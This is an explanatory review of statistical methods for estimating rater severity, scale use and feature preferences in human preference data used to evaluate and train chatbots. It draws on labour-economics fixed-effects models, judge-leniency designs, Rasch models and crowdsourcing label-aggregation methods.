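*A Users' Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa, 2026) explains that only workers who change firms make it possible to separate worker effects from firm effects. The worker effect stays the same when a worker moves, so if their pay rises by 10%, the rise is evidence about the firms.

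For ratings, a response corresponds to a worker and a rater to a firm, so a response that two raters score is like a worker who changes firms. If Ana gives a response a 6 and Ben gives it a 4, Ben seems to be two points stricter, regardless of the response's quality. If Ben and Chloe score another response and Chloe's score is a point lower than Ben's, we can infer that Chloe is three points stricter than Ana, although they never scored the same response. This indirect comparison is less reliable than a direct one because it includes the noise in four scores instead of two.

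Raters can be compared only if a chain of shared responses connects them. *Estimating Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) makes the same point about wages, where the estimates depend on the network of who worked where and that network has to be connected. Bonhomme and colleagues describe a check that starts with one worker, adds every firm that employed that worker, then adds everyone who worked at those firms, and repeats until the set stops growing. The same procedure works for responses and raters. Even within a connected set, adding a point to every response's quality and subtracting a point from every rater's leniency leaves the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore fix the average rater effect at zero, so "strict" means strict relative to the other raters in the set.

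A connected network can still have too few links to estimate a rater's leniency accurately. If only a few shared responses link Ben to everyone else, the noise in those scores distorts his estimated leniency. This makes raters look more different than they are. It also makes strict raters appear to have received better responses, because overestimating Ben's leniency means underestimating the quality of the responses he scored. Economists call the equivalent problem limited-mobility bias. *High wage workers and low wage firms* (2008) showed that it gets worse as fewer workers change firms, and that it affects any model with two sets of fixed effects.

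The bias has been large in practice. *How Much Should we Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting?* (Bonhomme, Holzheu and colleagues, 2022) compared earlier studies with corrected estimates for five countries. In the middle half of the earlier estimates, firms accounted for 15% to 25% of the variance in earnings. The corrected range was 5% to 13% with one method and 6% to 16% with another, the leave-out correction of Kline and colleagues. So much of the variance that economists had attributed to firms was noise.

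Noise can also make stable effects look inconsistent. Kline and colleagues estimated Italian firms' effects on pay separately for younger and older workers. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.54 before correcting for noise and nearly 0.9 after. An uncorrected analysis of raters could therefore exaggerate how much raters differ and also understate how consistent each of them is.

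Overlap matters for comparisons too, although severity cancels. Suppose the longer response was usually the more accurate one in Ana's pairs but not in Ben's. If the regression doesn't include accuracy, Ana will appear to care more about length. Giving both raters the same pairs solves this, because we can then give each pair its own constant:

P(first response of pair m chosen by rater j) = σ(q_m + d_j·z_m)

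Here q_m includes everything about the pair that affects all raters equally, including accuracy and the average effect of length. The individual deviations, d_j, can therefore be measured only relative to one another. The pair constants are also incidental parameters, which is a reason to collect many judgments of each shared pair.

### Who decides what a rater sees

If responses are assigned to raters at random, each rater gets similar responses on average, so differences between raters' averages come from the raters themselves and from chance. Economists use the same reasoning to study judges, patent examiners and other officials. *Leniency Designs* (2025) explains that offices often assign cases at random for fairness, or nearly at random because of shift rotations. A judge who releases more defendants than colleagues do is then probably more lenient. Economists mostly measure leniency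 in order to estimate how release or a patent affects the person who gets it. When they calculate a judge's leniency for a particular case, they usually leave that case out of the average, for the same reason that Kline and colleagues leave out observations.

Using leniency in this way requires more than random assignment. Economists usually also assume that a judge who is more lenient overall is at least as lenient on every kind of case. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) tested the assumptions jointly and rejected them for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. The result is a reason to doubt that one number can rank judges on all cases, though it doesn't mean that the judges' averages were wrong. One number may not be able to rank raters either, since someone can be strict about facts and lenient about style.

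Random assignment can also separate a rater's effect from the effect of the rater's working conditions. *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability* (Boscardin, Wijnen-Meijer and ten Cate, 2016) studied 25 clinicians who assessed medical graduates in a simulated hospital ward. The clinicians rotated at random through three roles. In the role where they saw only a graduate's final report, they marked communication with colleagues about half a point lower on a five-point scale. Accounting for the role reduced the raters' share of the variance in those marks from 19% to 15%. If each clinician had kept one role throughout, it would have been impossible to tell a strict clinician from a role that leads to low marks.

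The wage model does not require random assignment. As Bonhomme, Lamadon and Manresa point out, good workers may move to generous firms, because the model includes both effects. But moves must be unrelated to the noise. Similarly, with ratings, a company may send poor responses to strict raters, but it should not ask for a second score only when the first looks wrong. Such scores tend to contain large errors, which would bias the comparison between the two raters.

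Rater effects are probably hardest to estimate when raters write their own prompts, as participants did in PRISM and in much of Community Alignment. Suppose all raters have the same tastes, with a weight of 0.8 on length for practical questions and no preference about length in personal conversations. Ben asks practical questions 80% of the time and Chloe 20%. Their estimated weights will be about 0.6 and 0.2, and we might conclude that Ben likes long answers more than Chloe does. More judgments would only make us more confident of this. Shrinkage wouldn't help either, because it corrects for sampling noise, and this difference comes from the mix of prompts each rater wrote.

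Prompts can also give a misleading picture of the average rater. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment raters tended to reject responses that emphasized environmental sustainability, although 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the prompts.

A standard random-effects model assumes that individual effects are unrelated to people's circumstances. Dano and colleagues warn that this is often implausible when people choose those circumstances themselves. One remedy, from Yair Mundlak, is to let the individual effects depend on observed variables, such as each rater's mix of topics. Another is to estimate separate weights for practical and personal prompts. Both work only for differences that the analyst has measured. Asking all raters to judge some of the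 same prompts is more reliable.

### The many-facet Rasch model for scores

Testing organizations have to compare essays that different examiners marked. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which extends the model that Georg Rasch developed for test questions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply it to OpenAI's summary ratings. For each pair of adjacent scores, k − 1 and k, it gives the odds that a rater awards the higher one:

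log( P(score k) / P(score k − 1) ) = θ_n − δ_i − ρ_j − h_jk

Here θ_n is the quality of response n, δ_i is the difficulty of doing well on criterion i, such as coherence or factual accuracy, and ρ_j is the severity of rater j. The threshold h_jk is rater j's reluctance to give a score of k rather than k − 1. Suppose a summary's quality is 1, the criterion's difficulty is 0.2, and the threshold is 0. When choosing between k − 1 and k, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 picks k 79% of the time, and a strict rater with a severity of 0.5 picks it 57% of the time.

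A rater's thresholds describe how they use the scale. If the thresholds are far apart, a response has to be much better to move up a category, so the rater's scores bunch in the middle. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure this spread by the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds. The model separates scale use from severity, so it can distinguish a rater who marks everything down from one who only avoids the top score, which the constant from a simple average can't do.

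With only two possible scores, the formula reduces to a logistic regression with a constant for every response and every rater, so it has the same problems. Each response's quality is an incidental parameter estimated from a handful of scores. Raters also need to score some of the same responses, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per response, with links between groups of raters.

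Their own data fall short of that. Many summaries had scores from only one rater, though raters often scored different summaries of the same article. The researchers fitted the model separately for each of the 19 methods of producing summaries. They also tried a single model with the method as an additional term, but they could not identify its parameters from the data. Each separate fit has its own zero point, so a severity of 0.5 in one is comparable with 0.5 in another only if something links the two, such as the same group of raters.

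The standard formula also gives each rater one severity for all responses, so it can't represent Farah, who marks bulleted responses down and scores everything else normally. An analyst would have to add a term for the combination of rater and feature, which amounts to adding a random slope to the Rasch model.

### How much data, and what kind

The best number of judgments per rater depends on the goal, and estimating how much raters differ requires many raters. The standard error of the estimate of τ² is roughly (τ² + V)·√(2/(J − 1)), where J is the number of raters. With τ at 0.42 (τ² of about 0.18) and 2,000 comparisons in total, the standard error is about 0.05 for 100 raters making 20 comparisons each and about 0.09 for ten raters making 200 each. For a fixed total, the best number per rater is about 4/τ², which is 23 for this feature and 83 for one with a τ of 0.22. With fifteen raters,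 as in the summary ratings, the standard error would be nearly 40% of τ² even with unlimited judgments from each.

Describing individual raters requires more judgments from each. A shrinkage weight of 0.8 requires about 16/τ² comparisons per rater, which is 91 for the prose feature and 331 for the other feature. Community Alignment's shared prompts provide the necessary overlap, but its median rater made 67 comparisons, too few for either feature. The median PRISM participant made far fewer.

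These figures assume that the responses in each pair differ clearly on the feature, and that the version with more of it is not usually the better one. Formatting the same text as prose and as a list would come close to this. A company that wanted to measure 100 raters' weights for prose could show all of them the same 90 such pairs, randomize which version comes first, and repeat some of the pairs a month later in the opposite order.

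## How crowdsourcing research models unreliable and biased raters

The regressions in the previous section measure how raters' preferences differ, but crowdsourcing researchers have mostly studied how to recover correct answers from people who make mistakes. Marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk let anyone buy labels from hundreds of strangers. Some of them are experts, and others click at random to get paid. Buyers usually can't check the labels because they don't already have the right answers.

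### Guessing the answers and the error rates together

The standard method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate individual error rates in patient records even when nobody knows the patient's true response. The problem is circular. If we knew the right answers, we could count each rater's mistakes. If we knew how often each rater makes mistakes, we could weight the votes and work out the right answers. Dawid and Skene alternate between the two. Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, write out the steps for yes-or-no questions:

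1. For each item, guess the probability μ that the true answer is yes. The first guess is the share of raters who said yes.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and estimate two numbers for each rater: how often they say yes when the true answer is yes (sensitivity) and how often they say no when it is no (specificity).
3. Recalculate μ for every item, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
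4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

μ = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here p is the estimated share of items whose true answer is yes. The number a is the probability of the item's votes if its true answer is yes, and b is their probability if it is no. We calculate a and b by multiplying the probabilities of the individual votes, which assumes that raters err independently. When a question has more than two possible answers, each rater gets a table of error rates, with a row for every true answer and a column for every answer given.

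Suppose Gus, Hana and Ivo each say whether four responses are factually correct:

| Response | Gus | Hana | Ivo | First guess of μ | μ after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| 3 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | no | no | no | 0 | 0.02 |

The first guesses add up to 2, so we estimate that two of the four responses are correct, and p is 0.5. Gus said yes to responses 1 and 2, whose guesses add up to 1.67. His sensitivity is therefore 1.67/2, or 0.83, and his specificity is also 0.83. Hana's numbers are the same. Ivo said yes to responses 1 and 3, so his sensitivity is 1.33/2, or 0.67, and his specificity is also 0.67.

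Response 2 got the votes yes, yes and no. If it is correct, the probability of those votes is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.33, or about 0.23. If it is incorrect, the probability is 0.17 × 0.17 × 0.67, or about 0.02. The new μ is 0.93, up from 0.67. In the second round, the estimated accuracies of Gus and Hana rise to 0.95, and Ivo's falls to 0.53. With more rounds, Ivo's estimate approaches 0.5, the accuracy of a coin flip, and the other two approach 1.

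The model would fit the votes equally well if all the true answers were reversed and every rater's error rates changed to match. Starting from the majority vote normally prevents this reversal, so the method relies on most raters being right more often than wrong.

### Difficulty, expertise and spammers

The basic model gives a rater the same error rates on every item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, add the difficulty of the item:

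P(label is correct) = σ(skill of rater × easiness of item)

On a very hard item, every rater has close to a 50% chance of answering correctly. A rater with negative skill reliably gives the wrong answer, so the model can reverse that rater's votes.

Their simulation shows why difficulty matters. Good raters were right on 95% of hard images and bad ones on 54%, while everyone was right on the easy half. Averaged over both kinds, the bad raters have an accuracy of 77% and the good ones 97.5%, so a model that ignores difficulty gives a good rater about three times the weight of a bad one. On hard images, the weight should be about 18 times as large. The share of wrong final labels was 11.2% for majority voting, 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 4.5% with difficulty included. (Whitehill and colleagues give the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but majority voting would then almost never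 fail among 50 raters. The results fit a ratio of 1 to 25.)

The gain was similar in a test with real people, who judged whether smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. The model matched the verdicts of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, while majority voting matched them on 72%.

Other extensions let a rater's skill depend on the kind of item. Yan and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, found that a rater's accuracy can vary across the items in a real task. Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, describe each image and each rater by several numbers, so that two raters can be good at different images.

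Raykar and Yu concentrate on spammers, whom they define as people whose answers don't depend on the true answer. A rater's score is

(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

The score is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for a spammer. Someone who says yes to 80% of responses without reading them has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2, so their score is 0. If 80% of the responses are correct, this person is still right 68% of the time, which might look acceptable. A rater who is wrong 90% of the time scores 0.64, the same as one who is right 90% of the time, because the first rater's answers are just as useful once we reverse them. Raykar and Yu's algorithm removes spammers as it goes and re-estimates the labels from the remaining raters.

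In the example above, Ivo's score after the second round is 0.003, so a researcher would probably dismiss him.

### Crowd-BT and its limits

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the approach to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, adds a reliability, η, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = η_j · σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_j) · σ(r_B − r_A)

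A rater with an η of 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, one with an η of 0.5 chooses at random, and one with an η of 0 follows the reverse of the common ranking. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, a rater with an η of 1 picks A 73% of the time, compared with 68% for an η of 0.9 and 32% for an η of 0.1.

A single number can place a rater only somewhere between the common ranking and its opposite. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) object in *From Social to Individuals* that this is too coarse for preferences, since people can depart from the consensus without opposing it. Farah, who dislikes lists but otherwise judges like everyone else, would get a lower η, so the model would also discount her choices between two plain-text responses, although nothing is wrong with those.

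### A common ranking with a few personal ones

Xu and colleagues built their alternative on HodgeRank, a method that finds the scores whose differences come closest to the votes. The remaining mismatch consists of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles can arise even when every rater is careful and consistent. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each win in the cycle is by two votes to one.

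HodgeRank leaves the cycles unexplained. In the mixed-effects version, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, attribute them to individual raters:

y = (θ_A + δ_jA) − (θ_B + δ_jB) + γ_j + noise

Here y is positive if rater j prefers A and negative if they prefer B. The common score of A is θ_A, and δ_jA is the amount by which rater j's own score for A differs from it. The constant γ_j is the rater's position bias.

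With 30 items and 500 raters, giving each rater a personal score for every item means 15,000 scores, far more than the votes could usually support. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that personal deviations from the common ranking are sparse, or exactly zero for most raters. Their algorithm starts with the common ranking alone and adds personal terms step by step, first for raters who deviate strongly and have made many comparisons. The researchers stop when the model best predicts votes that they held back.

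Shrinkage moves every rater's estimate toward the average. The sparse model instead leaves most raters exactly at the average and gives a few their own rankings. It should work better than shrinkage when a small group is unusual, and worse when everyone differs a little.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues simulated 500 annotators who made 150,494 comparisons of 30 items. Each annotator had a 40% chance of a personal ranking and, separately, a 40% chance of a position bias. On held-out comparisons, the average error was 0.1298 for HodgeRank and 0.0948 for the mixed-effects model.

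The simulation's settings explain both figures. No model could predict the noise, which has a variance of 0.09. Personal rankings and position biases add about 0.04, so a method that ignores them has an error of 0.13. The mixed-effects model removed almost nine-tenths of this avoidable error. However, the researchers generated the data from the same equation that they fitted, and each annotator made 100 to 500 comparisons, more than most raters make in preference datasets.

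The method also reduced error on real data. When 94 volunteers compared the ages of people in 30 photographs, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.45. When 340 people compared colleges, it fell from 0.82 to 0.72, but only seven of them got a personal ranking. The average participant made about 26 comparisons, too few to show a reliable deviation.

An annotator's personal ranking can reflect a clicking habit rather than personal taste. In a third study, on image quality, nine of the ten annotators with the clearest personal rankings had clicked the same side every time. Because their choices had nothing to do with the images, their estimated scores were all near zero, far from the common ranking. Xu and colleagues traced the habit to the platform, where the left button was the default.

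### When most raters share a bias

Dawid and Skene's method, its extensions for difficulty and spammers, and Crowd-BT all assume that a correct answer or ranking exists, but they differ in how they describe raters' departures from it. Without an answer key, the votes are the only evidence of what is correct. In the example with Gus, Hana and Ivo, the algorithm rated Gus and Hana highly because they agreed. If Gus and Hana say yes to any response that sounds confident, and Ivo looked up the facts, then Ivo was right about all four responses and Gus and Hana were right about only half.

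The same thing can happen with any amount of data. Suppose five people compare pairs of answers to factual questions, shown in random order, and the longer answer is the more accurate one in 60% of pairs. Four raters judge by length, and each picks the longer answer 90% of the time. The fifth, Noor, checks the facts and picks the more accurate answer 90% of the time. Each of the four therefore picks the more accurate answer in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of pairs.

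We run Dawid and Skene's method on the votes. It fits a hidden label that makes the raters' errors independent of one another, and "the first answer is longer" meets this condition exactly. Measured against that label, the four length raters are 90% accurate. Noor is 58% accurate, because she picks the longer answer in 90% of the pairs where it is better and 10% of the others. Their accuracies at picking the better answer are the reverse, 58% for the length raters and 90% for Noor. The method therefore gives each length rater nearly seven times Noor's weight, and more pairs would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

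The method fails when raters err on the same items for a reason that the model leaves out. Length is one such reason, because the table of error rates has a row for "the first answer is better" but no row for "the shorter answer is better". A shared tendency doesn't always cause this failure. Suppose every rater approves 90% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones. Most responses of both kinds then get a majority of yes votes, but the method can still distinguish them if there are enough votes and the raters' errors are independent.

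Medical researchers found this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. Torrance (1994) studied diagnostic tests whose errors depend on one another and found that the method usually underestimates the error rates of the dependent observers. It overestimates those of any independent observers in the same group.

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) gives conditions under which the estimated error rates can't be higher than the true ones. The main condition is that the votes are related to the truth only through the hidden label. The four length raters satisfy it, but Noor does not, because she responds to accuracy itself.

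Spencer also compares such estimates with known answers. In a study of 666 people, the first of three hearing tests wrongly indicated an impairment in 40.1% of those who had none, but the model estimated 12.9%. The model underestimated both kinds of error for all three tests. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derive the formulas for three tests and conclude that the estimates have no basis when the errors are not independent.

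In another of Spencer's examples, which is closer to human judgment, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about bad grades, using three differently worded questions, and checked the answers against university records. Of those who had received a D or an F, 26.2% denied it on the first question, but the model estimated this rate at 2.1%. Presumably many of the same people forgot or concealed the grade whatever the wording, so the model classified them as never having received a D or an F.

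Mixed-effects HodgeRank has the same weakness, because it measures personal deviations from the common ranking. In the study of ages, the common ranking ranked a 46-year-old as older than a 51-year-old. One annotator whose ranking was far from everyone else's had those two in the right order.

A developer training a reward model risks removing or discounting raters who lack a bias that the others share. The resulting data would show more agreement but also more bias, and further training can enlarge that bias.

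### Questions with known answers

A shared bias is easy to detect if someone knows the right answer. Crowdsourcing buyers commonly mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know, and judge raters by those. Raykar and Yu cite the company CrowdFlower as an example. Whitehill and colleagues can also fix the labels of known items in their model, which may improve the estimates for everything else. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) uses a comparatively small set of expert labels to estimate each non-expert's accuracy.

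Gold questions can make a biased group of raters look excellent unless some of the questions go against the bias. If Noor and the length raters judge 20 pairs in which the longer answer is correct, each of them will get about 18 right. If the shorter answer is correct in all 20, Noor will still get about 18 right, but the length raters will each get about two. To test for length bias, a developer could add empty sentences to a good answer and ask raters to compare the padded version with the original, or pair a short correct answer with a long one that contains an error.

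Expert labels help only if the experts don't share the bias. The question must also have a right answer, and even a factual question can have more than one. In Spencer's example, a defendant committed the crime, but the evidence was too weak to prove it. The correct verdict is "guilty" if we ask what happened and "not guilty" if we ask what the prosecution proved. A gold question about whether a secular or a religious reply is better for someone in mourning would only measure how far a rater agrees with whoever wrote the question.

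### Disagreement as information

Such cases led some researchers to question the assumption of a single correct label. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews more than 120 works on disagreement in language data and traces early criticism to a 2015 paper by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty. The criticism grew as researchers collected more labels for subjective qualities such as offensiveness. In 2023 Federico Cabitza and colleagues formalized perspectivism, the position that models should represent people's different views instead of reducing them to one label.

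Models that follow Dawid and Skene predict one hidden label and treat disagreement with it as error. Newer models predict each person's answer or the distribution of answers. They can represent Noor and the length raters separately, but they don't determine who is right.

Some disagreement is still error. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A model that treated every disagreement as a difference in viewpoint would fit much of this noise.

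Recent work on evaluating AI systems combines the two traditions. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) estimate a table of error rates for each rater but keep the resulting probabilities instead of converting them into definite labels. In the earlier example, response 2 would earn 0.93 of a point instead of a full point. A system's score is the average of the points its responses earn.

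Bonagiri and colleagues proposed a method meant to produce rankings that stay the same when some raters drop out. They tested it on human judgments of six chatbots' answers to the MT-Bench questions, where raters were unanimous on only 16.6% of responses. Their method gave the most stable ranking and majority voting the least stable. On a dataset of abusive conversations, where raters were unanimous 78.4% of the time, every method gave the same ranking. On a small medical dataset, their method was slightly less stable than the others.

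Stability is a limited goal, since a ranking based on a bias that all the raters share would also be stable. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes independent errors, and that correlated biases may violate this assumption.

### How many raters per item

Evaluators commonly ask three to five people about each item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) uses simulations based on real ratings to estimate how often a comparison between two AI systems would give a repeatable result. It concludes that one to five raters per item is often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. Adding raters is better when a system has to match the whole range of opinion, but adding items is generally better when it only has to match the majority's answer. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

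Those simulations treated the ratings of different items as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using ratings of 350 chatbot conversations by 123 people who each rated every conversation. They simulated two systems, one that reproduced the raters' judgments and one that did the same with 30% of the answers changed at random. When they measured how closely each system matched the distribution of ratings, 1,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference between the systems. But the best number of raters per conversation was 100 if the simulation kept track of who gave each rating, and 40 if it didn't.

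Smaller differences were harder to detect. When 20% of the answers were changed and accuracy was measured against the most common answer, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect the difference if the simulation ignored raters' identities, but even 50,000 were not enough if it kept track of them.

A simple calculation shows why it matters which rater cast each vote. Suppose the chance of preferring system A varies across raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If five people make 1,000 comparisons each, the standard error of A's win rate is about 4.5 points, and almost all of it comes from which five people took part. An analyst who treated the 5,000 votes as independent would report 0.7 points. If fifty people made 100 comparisons each, the true standard error would be about 1.6 points.

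The recommended number of ratings varies widely between datasets. For social media comments that groups of people had rated in batches of 20, Pandita and colleagues found that one rater per comment was best for measuring accuracy, but accounting for the batches raised the total needed from 500 ratings to 2,500. Most other public datasets would not allow the same analysis because they lack either persistent rater identifiers or enough ratings per item.

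## How much raters differ and whether the differences last

The few datasets that identify raters show that people differ in how harshly they rate, how they use a scale, and how much weight they give to particular features. There is much less evidence on whether these differences last, because researchers have rarely shown the same responses to the same people twice.

### Severity among fifteen raters

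The 15 people who scored news summaries for OpenAI had training and a detailed scoring guide but still often disagreed. They gave each summary four scores from 1 to 7, for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found 371 summaries that at least two people had scored. On factual accuracy, the scores matched 68.5% of the time but were two or more points apart 22.6% of the time. Most scores were 7s, so many of the matches would have happened by chance. Weighted kappa, a measure that allows for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy.

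Some of this disagreement came from particular raters. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish estimated each rater's severity for each of the 19 systems that produced summaries. Most estimates were close to zero, but three raters were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also tended to use the middle of the scale.

The same raters stood out across systems, so these differences probably reflect real habits. But the 19 estimates for each rater are not independent. Most raters scored all the summaries of each article they read, so an article that was hard to summarize could lower a rater's scores for every system. If nobody else scored those summaries, the model can't fully separate the article's difficulty from the rater's severity.

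Adjusting for these habits changed the ranking of the systems. By average score, the best AI system was T5, which was trained on human-written news summaries. A similarly trained system came second, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above the previous top two and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

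Severe raters can distort a ranking only if they score some systems more often than others. That probably happened to some extent, because the 639 articles received 6,312 ratings, or about ten each, too few to cover all 19 systems every time. Rater 10 also scored one of the two winning models.

But severity doesn't explain the whole change. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a model with no rater terms, and the third-placed system had already moved up to second in that model. That move came from converting the scores to a different scale, on which the step from 6 to 7 can be larger than the step from 4 to 5. The separate fits also each have their own zero point, so if all of a system's raters were strict, their strictness would count as normal. The researchers call their results a proof of concept, which seems right, because the results are good evidence that a few raters were unusual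 but weaker evidence about which system was best.

### Offsets and slopes in PRISM

Raj's analysis of PRISM gives each participant an offset and a slope, and expresses severity in points on a 100-point scale. The offset is how high the person's scores are for responses to which a reward model gives the same score. The slope is how much the person's score rises when the reward model's score rises by one.

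The offsets have a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. For two participants picked at random, the offsets alone put their scores for the same response about 12 points apart on average, which is enough to matter when comparing one person's scores with another's.

Raj then tested how much the offsets and slopes help predict ratings not used to fit the model. With the same line for everyone, the typical error was 25.5 points.

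| What the prediction allows for | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Individual slopes only | 0.74% |
| Individual offsets only | 7.46% |
| Both | 8.58% |

Most of the benefit of knowing the participant therefore comes from a constant, which cancels in a comparison, so the 8.58% did not improve predictions of choices.

Slopes are also harder to interpret than offsets. A participant may have a low slope because they bunch their scores in the middle, or because they use the whole scale but their preferences differ from the reward model's scores. Only one participant had a slope below zero after shrinkage, so hardly anyone's scores clearly reversed the common ranking.

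With both adjustments, the typical error was still 23.3 points. The remaining error includes chance, qualities the reward model can't detect, and differences in taste that a single line can't describe.

### Feature weights in Community Alignment

Differences in taste do affect comparisons, and the best measurements of them come from Movva and colleagues, who estimated how much each feature's weight varies among the raters in Community Alignment. The table shows some of the features with the largest and smallest spreads. Movva and colleagues estimated the 18% in the last column, and the other figures in that column follow from assuming that the weights form a bell curve.

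| Feature of the response | Average weight | Spread (τ) | Raters who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Drafted text in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of ethical or social critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
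| No economic or financial framing | 0.07 | 0.08 | 19% |
| Focus on personal emotions | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |

These raters differ about twice as much on formatting as on anything else on the list. This is a little surprising, because the dataset's designers asked for responses with diverse values and got fairly uniform formatting. Still, about four in five raters prefer lists, and most of the others mildly prefer prose.

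The last column gives the share of raters who go against the majority, however weak their preferences. That share is about the same for economic framing and lists, but the disagreement over economic framing hardly matters because almost nobody has a strong preference about it. Disagreement matters most when the spread is large, whatever share of raters is in the minority.

A spread of 0.42 is enough to change which response a rater usually picks. Movva and colleagues find that writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers a response's win rate by 48 percentage points, so when two responses clearly differ in this way, the average rater picks the list about 74% of the time. On the same scale, a rater whose weight is one standard deviation more favorable to prose would pick the list about 46% of the time, and one whose weight is one standard deviation less favorable would pick it about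 90% of the time. Chatbots trained on each of these last two raters alone would learn quite different habits.

Some of this spread may come from the raters' topics, since they wrote many of their own prompts.

### Predicting a rater's other judgments

If a rater effect lasts, an estimate from some of a person's judgments should help predict the rest. Raj divided each participant's ratings in three ways. Prediction error fell by 8.58% when a random fifth of the ratings was withheld at a time, by 7.55% when each person's earlier ratings were used to predict the last fifth, and by 5.88% when the model was tested on a whole conversation it had not seen.

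The first of these tests is the easiest because it can use some of a person's ratings from a conversation to predict others from the same conversation. Anything that raised the person's scores in that conversation, such as a topic that suited the chatbots or a good mood, then helps the prediction. The drop from 8.58% to 5.88% suggests that nearly a third of the apparent rater effect was specific to the conversation and the rest carried over to other conversations.

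The split by time is a less demanding test than it sounds, because the dividing line can fall in the middle of a conversation. It also covers only the period when people took part in PRISM. It is good evidence that severity persists within a study, but it doesn't show whether a harsh rater will still be harsh six months later.

Movva and colleagues ran a similar test on feature weights. For the raters with the most judgments, they estimated each person's weight for prose from up to 16 conversations, then predicted that person's choices in the remaining conversations. The weights improved the predictions, and the improvement grew with the number of conversations used to estimate them. This is better evidence than the spread of 0.42 because the predicted choices were not used to estimate the weights.

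The improvement was small, at most 1.1% in AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. But we shouldn't expect much from a single weight, because most pairs don't differ on any given feature. With only a few training conversations, choosing those that differed most on formatting gave larger gains. The test still doesn't involve a long gap in time, and it doesn't rule out that a rater's usual topics explain the weight.

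### Recurring ways of filling in a form

Prolific makes a stronger claim about persistence, that people in HUMAINE have stable styles of judgment. Participants chose an overall winner and also compared the two chatbots on task performance, communication, fluidity and trust. The researchers sorted 48,864 votes by how these answers fitted together, ignoring which chatbot won:

- In 42% of votes, nearly everything favored the overall winner, with at most one tie.
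- In 41%, some qualities favored the winner and the rest were ties.
- In 17%, at least one quality favored the loser.

Among people with two or more comparisons, the same style recurred 2.7 times as often as chance would predict. "Style" here must mean one of the roughly 15 finer patterns the researchers find, not one of these three groups. Two random votes would fall into the same group about 37% of the time, so a rate 2.7 times as high would be about 100%, and nobody is that consistent. If all 15 patterns were equally common, two random votes would match about 7% of the time, and two votes by the same person about 18% of the time. The tendency would be real, but most people's next vote would still follow a different pattern.

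A rating pattern can also recur without reflecting a lasting taste. Someone in a hurry can pick the same chatbot on every line of the form and appear to have a decisive style, even if they barely read the responses and would choose the other chatbot tomorrow. Another person may use "tie" to mean "I didn't notice". Both habits would recur across topics and sessions, as Prolific found the styles did.

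Some evidence suggests that the patterns reflect more than form-filling. People were most willing to use the winning chatbot again when everything favored it (an average of 4.52 on a five-point scale) and least willing when something favored the loser (4.27). Votes in which the less trusted chatbot won were more common in subjects such as health and law. So the answers contain information about the conversations and help describe a particular judgment, but they don't show that the person will want the same thing next time.

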